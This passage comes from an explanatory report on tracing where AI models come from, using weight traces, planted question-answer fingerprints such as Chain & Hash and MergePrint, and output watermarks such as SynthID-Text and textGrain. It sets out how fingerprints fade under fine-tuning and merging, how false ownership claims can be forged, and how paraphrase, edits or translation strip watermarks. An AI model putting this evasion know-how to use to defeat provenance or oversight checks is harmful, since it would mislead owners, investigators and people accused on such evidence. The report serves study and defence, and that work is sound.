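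The inference is still reasonable because developers have little reason to initialize a model on one type of chip and train it on another, and the 24 disclosed models suggest that the two chips are usually the same type. But initialization takes very little computation, so the trace would look the same if a company had only a few Blackwell chips and did most of the training on other chips.

Estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less certain. Unemployment Labs estimates the computation for each training run as 6 × the weights used per token × the number of training tokens. It divides this by the computation one Blackwell chip could do at 35% of its maximum speed over the length of the run, typically two to three months. The best estimates range from about 500 chips for MiniMax-M3 to between 2,000 and 3,000 for Kimi K3. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 for DeepSeek-V3,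 which DeepSeek said it trained on 2,048 chips. However, the full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000, and Antipov's article gives about 4,500, so Unemployment Labs may have revised its estimate. All these estimates depend on the assumption that the chips that initialized each model also trained it.

Even proof that a company trained on Blackwell would not show that anyone broke the law, because the weights don't reveal where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to NVIDIA chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu: "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*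 also describes renting as apparently legal, at least until the proposed Remote Access Security Act takes effect. Unemployment Labs explicitly leaves open how the companies got access and whether they violated export controls.

The four companies do not appear to have responded publicly to the report. DeepSeek did not answer reporters' questions about the earlier allegations. NVIDIA said in December 2025 that it had seen no evidence of the alleged smuggling operation, which it called far-fetched.

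Renting chips overseas may soon be a less likely explanation for a Blackwell reading. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported on 25 November that new US rules will restrict Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres as well as to advanced chips. Such a reading could then be stronger evidence of a breach, but only if the company started the model after the rules took effect, and neither the seed nor the layout records that date.

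## Secret questions and answers trained into a model with Chain and Hash

Most of the tests described so far need the suspect model's weights, which a company that has copied a model can keep private. Outsiders can then only send prompts and look for a reply that no unrelated model would give. Such a reply helped expose the Llama3-V model in June 2024.

Two Stanford students and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, had released Llama3-V a few days earlier. Zhu (2024) reports in *Stanford AI team accused of copying China model* that Aljadery wrote the code. The model closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), users found very similar code with some variables renamed, and the same tokenizer, including special symbols that MiniCPM's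 developers had invented. ModelBest then confirmed that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ink texts on bamboo from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM's model. The MiniCPM team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters by hand and had not published the data.

The shared mistakes are better evidence than the shared ability to read the characters, because two models that learned the characters separately would often agree on correct readings but would have little reason to misread the same character in the same way. Comparing weights might have been less clear, because MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 would resemble other models built on Meta's Llama 3, which ModelBest's Liu Zhiyuan told Yicai Global was its base (*Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*). Shared mistakes don't prove that anyone copied weights,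 since a model trained on MiniCPM's replies could pick them up too. In this case, the code and tokenizer also pointed to copying, and the two students apologised.

ModelBest had not planned any of this, whereas an embedded fingerprint is a secret that the owner plants on purpose.

### Letting a hash choose the answers

An owner could make up ten odd questions and answers and train them into a model, but would then have difficulty convincing others that a rival's model came from it. If the rival's model replies "Absolutely" to an obscure question, the owner may have planted that answer, or may have tried thousands of questions and picked one that happened to get that reply.

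Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, propose a way to take the choice of answers out of the owner's hands. The three work at Microsoft. Their method has five steps:

1. The owner prepares a set of questions, Q, normally ten. They can be strings of ten random tokens, which a model memorises easily, or sensible but unusual questions, which a service would find harder to filter out.
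2. The owner prepares a list, R, of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, the owner computes a hash of that question joined to the whole question set and the whole answer list. The last byte of the digest, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives every selected answer with a probability of at least 90%.
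5. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the ten questions. A reply counts as a match if it begins with the selected answer, and two matches are enough for a claim.

In symbols, the third step is

answer number for qᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R) mod 256

where ‖ means joining texts end to end. For example, the digest of "hello" ends in the hexadecimal byte 24, which is 36 in decimal, so it would select answer 36. The digest of "Hello" ends in 69, which would select answer 105.

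Every digest depends on the whole set, so changing one comma in one question reassigns all ten answers. An owner who notices that a rival's model answers "Absolutely" to some question can't simply claim this as a secret pair, because there is only a 1 in 256 chance that the hash would select "Absolutely" for that question.

During the training in step four, Russinovich and colleagues surround the questions with random tokens, so that the model learns to respond to each question whatever comes before or after it. They also vary the system prompt, the instruction that a service's operator puts before each user's message. To protect the model's other abilities, they mix in ordinary questions and penalise changes in the probabilities of its most likely tokens. Most scores on six benchmarks either didn't fall or fell by less than 2%. The largest drop was 6.2%, for Llama-3-8B on a set of school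 mathematics problems.

### The odds of a chance match

Suppose an unrelated model is equally likely to give any of the 256 answers to each question. The probability of two or more matches in ten is 1 minus the probabilities of none and of exactly one:

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.0007

The false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,500 assumes that a model without the fingerprint picks each answer at random from the list of 256 phrases. In reality, a model can reply with anything, and Russinovich and colleagues found that models without the fingerprint gave the selected answer less than once in 1,000 times. Using 1/1,000 instead of 1/256 lowers the false-positive rate to about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000. A fingerprinted model that still gives each secret answer 90% of the time passes the test with a probability above 99.99%.

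These odds are for one suspect model. If an owner tested 1,000 unrelated models, each with a 0.0007 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be about 50%.

### False claims of ownership

The hash keeps an owner from picking answers, but a dishonest claimant can still search for questions that produce matches. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that a forger who has to match all ten answers succeeds with a probability of at most (1/256)¹⁰. However, their test requires only two matches. Someone could ask a rival's model ten questions whose natural answers are on the list, then keep rewording one of them and recomputing the hashes until two answers match. Each attempt would succeed with a probability of 0.0007 or slightly less, so the search would take fewer than 2,000 attempts on average, which a computer can make in well under a second.

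Requiring eight matches out of ten would make this search impractical, and a model that still gave each answer 90% of the time would pass 93% of the time. But the stricter rule would miss more copies that someone had since fine-tuned. The owner would do better to publish a digest of the question set before releasing the model. The digest would not reveal the questions, but it would later prove that the owner had not chosen them to fit the suspect model.

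Russinovich and colleagues use the order of releases to settle competing ownership claims. Suppose company P publishes a model, company A fine-tunes it and plants its own fingerprint, and a third company builds on A's version. Both P and A can find their fingerprints in the newest model. P supports its claim by showing that its fingerprint is also in A's version, while A's is missing from P's original. This shows which model came first, but it assumes that A had to train its fingerprint in. If A instead searched for a fingerprint that already worked on its model, that fingerprint might work on P's original too.

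Fingerprints that don't have to be added to a model are more exposed to this problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prompt2Fingerprint* that anyone who can query a model can derive such a fingerprint and falsely claim to own the model.

### Survival after fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a copied model may overwrite the secret pairs without knowing they exist. To see how many survive, Russinovich and colleagues trained fingerprinted models for three epochs, or full passes through the data, on Alpaca (a collection of general instructions), ChatDoctor (a set of medical conversations), or both. They calculated how many rounds of questions the owner would need for a 99% chance of seeing at least two different secret answers. A round appears to mean asking all ten questions once.

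| Model and further training | Type of question | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | random | 1 to 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | natural | 1 to 6, but 270 in one setting |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca then ChatDoctor | random | 2 to 6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca then ChatDoctor | natural | 3 to 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ChatDoctor | random | 1 to 25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ChatDoctor | natural | 1 to 2 |

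The ranges cover eight settings, one without a system prompt and seven with different ones, such as an instruction to answer like a pirate. When Russinovich and colleagues trained the fingerprint without varied system prompts, the pirate instruction alone hid it, even in models that nobody had fine-tuned.

Every extra round gives an unrelated model another chance to match, which makes the higher numbers in the table less reassuring. At the assumed rate of 1/1,000 per question, the false-positive rate rises from 0.0045% for one round to about 2.4% for 25 rounds and 72% for 270. The measured rates were below 1/1,000, so the real risk is smaller, but a match that takes hundreds of rounds is still poor evidence. An investigator should fix the number of rounds before starting.

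Quantization did much less damage. At 8 bits, it lowered the probability of the secret answers by less than 0.5% for most models, and by less than 2.5% for all of them.

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, got far worse results for Chain and Hash when they compared it with their own method. They planted it in LLaMA2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which at first gave 90%, 100% and 100% of the secret answers. They then fine-tuned each model for two epochs on one of three common datasets, Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly. No secret answers survived in eight of the nine combinations, and 10% survived in Qwen2.5 trained on ShareGPT.

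Xu and colleagues trained for fewer epochs and used LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, so heavier training can't explain this. But the two papers measured survival differently. If all ten pairs have weakened equally, a model that needs 25 rounds gives each secret answer only about 3% of the time. Asking each question once would then usually produce no matches, so a fingerprint could score 0% by Xu and colleagues' measure and still count as surviving by Russinovich and colleagues'.

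That does not explain the results for Llama-3-8B after training on Alpaca, which both teams tested. Without a system prompt, Russinovich and colleagues needed one round with random questions and two with natural ones. Needing two rounds implies a success rate of about 30% per question, and at that rate a single pass would have only about a 3% chance of finding nothing.

More likely, the two teams planted or queried the fingerprint differently. Russinovich and colleagues attribute much of its resistance to fine-tuning to the random tokens around the questions, and Xu and colleagues don't mention whether they used them. For the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Russinovich and colleagues also let the owner adjust the prompt format, which can matter because a model trained on one chat format may respond differently to another. Xu and colleagues seem to have used natural questions, since their Chain and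 Hash questions were far easier for a language model to predict than those of two other methods they tested. But the use of natural questions can't be the whole explanation, because they also survived in the Microsoft tests.

KinGuard itself trains a model on more than 300 invented stories about two families, then checks how well the model can continue them. Its scores after fine-tuning ranged from 62% to 100%, but these aren't comparable with the 0% for Chain and Hash. They give the probability that a secret story scores higher than an ordinary text, so guessing would give 50%. The 62% was for LLaMA2, and it looks weak because a LLaMA2 model that had never seen the stories scored 55%.

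Each team reported good results for its own method and poor ones for its rivals'. Russinovich and colleagues found that two earlier fingerprints nearly vanished when they changed the system prompt. Chain and Hash may not survive fine-tuning, but an owner can test this before release by fine-tuning a few fingerprinted copies. A suspect model that fails the fingerprint test may still be a copy, because research on deliberate removal has produced no black-box fingerprint that is guaranteed to survive a copier with full control of the model.

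### Survival after merging

Merging can weaken a fingerprint without any further training. Merging models that share a base produces the base plus a fraction of each model's difference from it. If planting the fingerprint moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, and the owner's model makes up 10% of the merge, only 0.004 of that 0.04 shift remains. Xu and colleagues found that merging a fingerprinted LLaMA2-7B with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, quickly erased Chain and Hash.

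Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025), in *MergePrint*, prepare for this by training the fingerprint on a simulated merge:

simulated merge = base + α × (owner's model − base)

They set α to 0.1 and adjust the owner's model until the simulated merge gives the secret answer. If a tenth of the difference is enough to produce the answer, the fingerprint should survive a real merge with the same share. The chosen answer is a single word, such as "transformer". To keep the changes to the model small, they first run an automated search for a question that already pushes the model towards that answer, which produces a long string of near-gibberish. The whole process takes less than ten minutes.

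Yamabe and colleagues merged three 7-billion-weight models, two of which had their own fingerprints. When a fingerprinted model made up 10% of the merge, the merged model still produced that fingerprint's secret word in at least 93% of attempts. With 3-billion-weight models, the rate at a 10% share was 58% to 98%, depending on the merging method. Two earlier fingerprints had nearly disappeared once the fingerprinted model's share fell to 50%.

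When a fingerprinted model was merged in equal parts with up to six others, the fingerprint survived with one merging method but disappeared with the other when the sixth was added. It also survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, 8-bit quantization and the removal of half the weights, but not the removal of 60%.

There is less evidence about false positives. None of the seven models tested without the fingerprint gave the secret word, but seven are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Because the method involves searching for a suitable question, a sceptic in a dispute could also ask whether the owner planted the answer or ran a similar search on the suspect model afterwards. Registering the pair before release would help here too.

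MergePrint does not cover distillation, and Yamabe and colleagues expect that a student model would not inherit the fingerprint. The student learns from the teacher's replies to ordinary prompts, and those prompts never trigger the secret answer. The bamboo-slip mistakes were different because they could appear in a reply to any user who asked about those characters.

### When a secret pair becomes public

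To prove a claim with Chain and Hash, the owner has to show somebody the whole set of questions, because checking even one answer requires all the questions that went into its hash. Once the questions are public, the operator of a copied model can block them. Anyone could also train the published questions and answers into an unrelated model, so later matches would prove much less.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that each pair works only once. An owner who planted a single set of ten pairs has enough for one dispute. An owner who planted several independent sets could reveal them one at a time, if the model can hold that many without performing worse.

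Earlier methods could plant only a few hundred question-answer pairs before the model's quality fell markedly. Nasery and colleagues attribute this to the use of random tokens as answers, since a model has to change a lot to give a random reply to a sensible question. They instead choose answers that are unusual but plausible. Their method sets aside the original model's most likely next tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the three next most likely. For example, a model asked for the official language of Germany would normally say "German", but the secret answer might be "Deutsch".

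During training, they also repeatedly pull the weights back towards their original values and mix in text from the original model. They planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B this way, with only a small loss on a standard set of benchmarks. More of these pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca than with the earlier methods.

Plausible answers are easier to give by accident, however. Since the method picks one of three tokens, an unrelated model could match each pair with a probability of up to 1/3. Nasery and colleagues give an upper limit for the false-positive rate when an owner tests M pairs and requires more than m matches:

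exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

The limit is 24% with ten pairs and a threshold of six, which is too high to be useful as evidence, but it falls below one in a million with 100 pairs and a threshold of 60, the same proportion. If each dispute used up 100 pairs, 24,576 pairs would be enough for about 245 disputes.

A large supply of question-and-answer pairs also lets an owner give each customer a differently marked copy. Russinovich and colleagues recommend that every two copies share at least two pairs, so that the owner can recognise a model that combines both copies. For N copies, this takes at least N × (N − 1) pairs. A hundred customers would require 9,900 pairs, with 198 in each copy.

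Because training every copy separately is slow, Chen and colleagues train a second network that takes a description of the fingerprint, such as a secret prompt and a customer's ID, and produces the weight changes needed to embed it in a single pass. They tested this on models with up to 7 billion weights.

If a marked copy turns up under another name, the fingerprint identifies the customer who received it. It can't show whether that customer broke the licence or someone else took the copy. When an employee of one of Mistral's business partners uploaded a leaked Mistral model in January 2024, a fingerprint of this kind could have identified the partner but not the employee.

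## SynthID-Text and watermarks in generated text

An output watermark puts a weak statistical pattern into a model's ordinary replies, so investigators can test a text without prompting the model. An essay or news article copied from a chatbot is sometimes the only evidence, and it is unlikely to contain the planted answer to a secret question. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the method Google DeepMind developed for Google's Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text helps establish which service produced a text, but not where that service's weights came from.

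### A tournament for every token

SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the software draws a token from them. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It hashes the previous four tokens together with a secret key, which gives a seed, rₜ.
2. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. It does this m times, once for each round of the tournament. The scores look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same four tokens always give the same scores.
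3. It draws 2ᵐ candidates according to the model's probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-round score goes through, and ties are settled at random. The winners meet in the second round under the second set of scores, and so on until one token is left.

With three rounds, this takes eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues normally use 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion, but the software can calculate the effect of a round without drawing anyone. With two candidates per match, a round changes the probability of token x from p(x) to

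p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)

where g(x) is the token's score and G is the total probability of all tokens that score 1.

Suppose the next word is "grey" with a probability of 70% or "overcast" with 30%. If only "overcast" scores 1, G is 0.3, and the probability of "grey" falls to 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 49%. If only "grey" scores 1, its probability rises to 91%. If both words score 0 or both score 1, it stays at 70%. These four cases are equally likely, so over many seeds the probability of "grey" still averages (49 + 91 + 70 + 70)/4 = 70%. Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark with this property non-distortionary. Matches between three candidates would make the watermark stronger, but would lower the average for "grey" to about 68%.

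The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the scores of the T tokens in the text and averages them over all m rounds:

Score(x) = (1/mT) Σₜ Σℓ gℓ(xₜ, rₜ)

Unwatermarked text should have an average score of about 0.5, because its author chose the words independently of the scores. Watermarked text should have a higher average, because the sampling favors tokens with high scores.

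### How strong the evidence is after 200 tokens

The calculation is simplest with a single round. When two different tokens compete, both score 0 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the winner scores 1, so marked text ideally averages 0.75. Unmarked text averages 0.5. Each of its scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard deviation of the average over 200 tokens is 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. The gap of 0.25 between the two averages is about seven times that, and unmarked text would average 0.75 or more less than once in a trillion times.

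*TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, tests for SynthID-Text with the same calculation in general form:

Z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

S is the sum of N scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of a single score in unmarked text, both 0.5 here. Flagging every text with a Z above 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. Dathathri and colleagues also offer a Bayesian detector that learns how to weight the scores. *TextSeal* avoids the Bayesian detector and points out that a false positive in legal or regulatory use can be a wrongful accusation. The formula for Z treats the scores as independent, but a text that repeats a phrase also repeats its scores, so a detector should count each repeated passage only once.

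Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before. Once a round has raised the probability of "grey" to 91%, the next can add little because the other words are already unlikely. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that in any existing watermark that stacks non-distortionary layers in this way, each successive layer must on average be less detectable. Detectors can compensate by giving the early rounds more weight, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes.

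### Facts, code and other predictable text

The ideal average of 0.75 assumes that the two candidates are always different tokens. If the model is so sure of the next token that both draws produce it, that token wins whatever its score. The expected score in one round is therefore

0.75 − 0.25 × Σ p(x)²

where the sum is the probability that both draws give the same token. For "grey" and "overcast" it is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the expected score is 0.605. For a token with a probability of 99%, the expected score is only about 0.505.

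A weak watermark takes much more text to detect. If the sum averages 0.9, the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025, and reaching seven standard deviations takes 20,000 tokens instead of 200.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the Principia. The next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words in which to encode a watermark. Proofreading also leaves little trace of a watermark, because the model chooses only the few words it corrects.

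It is less clear how much this matters for code. Anthropic expects code to carry less of the mark in general, because changing one term may break a program. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replying to a reader under *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, thinks most code leaves plenty of choice, such as what to name variables and how to solve the same small problem. Both can be right, because a long enough program can offer many such choices even if code generally carries less of the mark.

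Better models may make the problem worse. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can also reduce variety. Setting the temperature to zero leaves no random draw to mark, because the model then always picks the most likely token.

### Favouring a keyed list of tokens

An earlier method is simpler but does change the model's preferences. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use a key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score that the model gives every green token, before the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The next token brings a new list. A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, X. Goldwasser, in *Watermarking Notes*,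 gives the test:

Z = (X − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

N is the number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. If half the vocabulary is green and a text has 130 green tokens out of 200, Z is (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2.

Unlike the bias in SynthID-Text, this bias does not cancel out over many seeds. With δ = 2, "grey" has a probability of about 95% when it is the only green word of the two, and 24% when only "overcast" is green. Averaged over all four cases, its probability is about 65% instead of 70%, so the less likely word becomes more common. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the text more.

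Aaronson had proposed a method without this bias at OpenAI in 2022. It replaces the random numbers behind each draw with numbers that depend on a key and the preceding words. On average, every word keeps its original probability. But the same key and preceding words always lead to the same choice, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same reply. The tournament leaves some of the choice to chance. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) uses a version of Aaronson's method and restores variety by picking one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

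Someone without the key can still detect a "non-distortionary" watermark. Averaged over many keys, the word probabilities match those of the unwatermarked model, but a service that uses one key will favour the same words after the same four tokens every time. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that looks for such patterns by sending a model many prompts. The test detected SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma-7B, where the researchers had switched the watermark on. It shows only whether a service uses a watermark, and testing a particular text still requires the key.

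### The Gemini trial and later deployment

Before watermarking all Gemini replies, Google sent a random share of users' prompts to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without, and analysed about 20 million responses. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues also asked people to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant preference for either.

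This is good evidence that the mark did not annoy users, though a thumbs-up is a crude measure of quality. The trial did not measure how many of the responses a detector would have recognised. The mark adds little computation. In a test on a Gemma model, 30 rounds increased the time per token by 0.57%.

In 2024, Google used the watermark in the Gemini app and website. *Black-Box Detection* found no sign of it in the developer version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, consistent with Google's statements. By August 2026, Aaronson described it as deployed in all Gemini text models. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also open-sourced the watermark for models run with Hugging Face's tools.

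Other companies began to mark text in 2026, when the EU started to require it. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with the mark, including several older ones, and covers Claude when accessed through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

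OpenAI had decided against Aaronson's watermark because, as Aaronson recalls, it feared that customers would move to a competitor that didn't watermark its text. In October 2026, it introduced a different method, textGrain. Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper report, quotes a simplified example from Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's paper. A model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but with any one key the choice is less random, with about 0.88 bits of entropy instead of 1. textGrain limits how much entropy the watermark may remove.

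| Service | Method | Where it applies | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | SynthID-Text | Gemini text models | few people; Google restricts access heavily |
| Claude | a version of SynthID-Text | worldwide | regulators, media, researchers and other eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | the EU; optional for API customers everywhere | researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

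Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in using SynthID. SynthID is also the name of Google's watermarks for images and audio, so the list does not show which of these companies use the text watermark. OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

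Anthropic's detector cannot recognise another company's watermark, even if both use SynthID-Text, because their keys differ. An investigator with an anonymous text would therefore have to ask one company after another to test it, and each extra test adds another chance of a false match.

### Short, edited and translated texts

The most detailed recent figures are for textGrain rather than SynthID-Text. Fan's article and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) report these figures from OpenAI's own tests, all at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

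| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unchanged | 92% |
| The same with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

Two hundred tokens are about 150 English words, so the detector would miss around a fifth of unedited passages of that length. Rijo reports that the detector did substantially worse on mathematics, but OpenAI's text gives no percentages for it.

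Replacing a quarter of the words destroys most of the evidence because a token's score depends on the tokens before it. In SynthID-Text, a token keeps its original score only if it and the four tokens before it are all unchanged. Replacing 10% of tokens at random leaves about 59% (0.9⁵) that meet this condition, and replacing 25% leaves about 24% (0.75⁵). In the one-round example, the seven standard deviations would fall to about 4.2 with 10% replaced and 1.7 with 25% replaced. The
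second figure is below the 2.33 needed for a 1% false-positive rate. OpenAI's method differs in its details, but its detection rates fall in much the same way.

A shorter context would make the watermark more robust to edits, since each edit would affect fewer scores. But the same context would then recur more often, and the software would favour the same words each time, which could make the text repetitive. SynthID-Text already has to omit the watermark wherever the same four tokens have occurred earlier in the reply.

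Paraphrasing by another model changes many words at once, though some phrases usually survive. In follow-up work summarised by Adobe, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their keyed-list mark could survive paraphrasing by people and machines, but it was weaker and took more text to detect. After strong human paraphrasing, detection took about 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. This result does not carry over directly to SynthID-Text, whose mark is less forceful.

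Translation by a person or an unmarked model should erase this kind of watermark almost completely, because it replaces nearly every token. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that translation can cause a detector to miss the watermark, but neither gives a detection rate. If Claude translates the text, the result carries Claude's watermark, even if a human wrote the original.

Mistral reports that its new method detected 91% to 95% of marked 256-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, outperforming SynthID-Text and textGrain with a similar loss of variety. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it had tested, including SynthID-Text. An independent comparison on edited text would be more useful than either company's results.

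A university that checked 10,000 essays written without a chatbot would wrongly flag about 100 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 10 at 0.1%. OpenAI said it did not open the detector to the public because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks.

### Why no mark can survive every rewrite

Aaronson cites a theoretical result by Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof. The assumptions are that someone trying to remove the watermark can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer, that small changes often preserve quality, and that enough small changes can turn one good answer into practically any other.

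If all this holds, the person can end up with something close to a random good answer to the same prompt. The detector can't flag many such answers without also flagging text that people wrote themselves, so it must miss the rewritten text most of the time. The argument applies to every watermark with a low false-positive rate, and the person doesn't need the key.

The assumptions are more plausible for an essay question, which has an enormous number of good answers, than for a legal clause, which may allow few changes. The result also does not imply that removal is easy or that ordinary editing achieves it. Some researchers are trying to mark the meaning of a text rather than its exact words. Aaronson expects this to make removal a lot harder, though without any theoretical guarantee.

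### Forged marks

A forged mark can also lead to a false accusation. Anyone who obtained a company's key could mark any text in its name. Dathathri and colleagues list two other dangers, stealing and spoofing, in which an outsider learns enough about the pattern from marked text to imitate it. A study for the European Commission (2026) accordingly treats how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability.

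A watermark detector's false-positive rate does not account for forged watermarks. A rate of 1% means that 1% of ordinary unmarked texts score high enough by chance to be flagged. A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a high score, but somebody may still have deliberately made the text score high.

A genuine watermark can also mislead. If Claude writes a harmless article and someone then inserts a false claim about a politician, most of the original words remain. The detector may therefore correctly find the watermark, even though Claude did not write the claim. Making a watermark more resistant to editing increases this risk, because people can change more of the text without removing the watermark.

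Anthropic describes a detected mark as a sign that Claude was probably involved at some point. The mark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it contains no information about the user. A developer's records of its service's output could provide stronger evidence, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that keeping and searching such records raises privacy concerns.

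### Watermarks for open-weight models

SynthID-Text works only if whoever runs the model also runs the watermarking software. As Raschka notes, the technique applies at inference and needs no retraining. The weights are therefore the same with or without it. When a developer publishes them, other people generate text with their own software, which normally has no watermarking step and doesn't have the developer's key. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models for this reason.

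If a thief copied Gemini's weights but not Google's key and watermarking software, the copy would generate text without the watermark. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a model has a separate origin, and weight comparisons or planted questions would be better ways to investigate.

To mark the output of an open model, the developer has to change the weights themselves. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) showed that weights can carry a mark by detecting SynthID-Text's pattern in the output of student models trained on marked text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues used this effect deliberately, training models to imitate a watermarked teacher. The models then produced marked text with ordinary sampling. But marks that hardly distort the text took much more training to learn, and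 further fine-tuning on normal, unmarked text removed the ability to produce marked text.

*GaussMark* (Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, 2025) instead adds a small, secret, random change to some of the weights. To test a text, the owner calculates which slight changes to the weights would make that text more probable and checks whether the secret change points in the same direction. If the text has nothing to do with the marked model, the two directions should agree only by chance. The test requires the weights, which the owner has.

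Such a mark also has to survive the modifications people make to a model after downloading it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested existing methods against common modifications, including fine-tuning, quantization and merging, and concluded that none was durable. Merging dilutes the change that carries the mark, just as it dilutes a planted question and answer.

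## Identifying a model behind resold access from its replies

A customer who buys access to a model through a reseller, known as a relay, sees only text and has to trust the relay about which model wrote it. Relays forward prompts to a developer's service and return the replies, usually at a steep discount. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (China Newsweek, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the operator registers or buys ChatGPT and Claude accounts in bulk, pools them behind a server outside China, and undercuts the official price, in some cases by 97%. Relays can also cut costs by serving a cheaper model, and China's Ministry of State Security warned on 8 June 2026 that some pass off low-end models as high-end ones. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports an occupant's claim that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold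 access to Claude.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 relays used in 187 academic papers and tested three of the relays. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from a US medical exam through Google's official service, while the model sold under that name through the three relays averaged about 37%. A gap that large shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the model that replied.

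Claude's watermark could help, but most customers have no access to Anthropic's detector and would have to rely on behavioural signatures.

### Writing habits

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 from each to train a classifier, a program that reads a text and estimates the probability that each of the five models wrote it. On the remaining replies, it picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

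To find out what gave the models away, they altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| Change to the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words shuffled | 88.9% |
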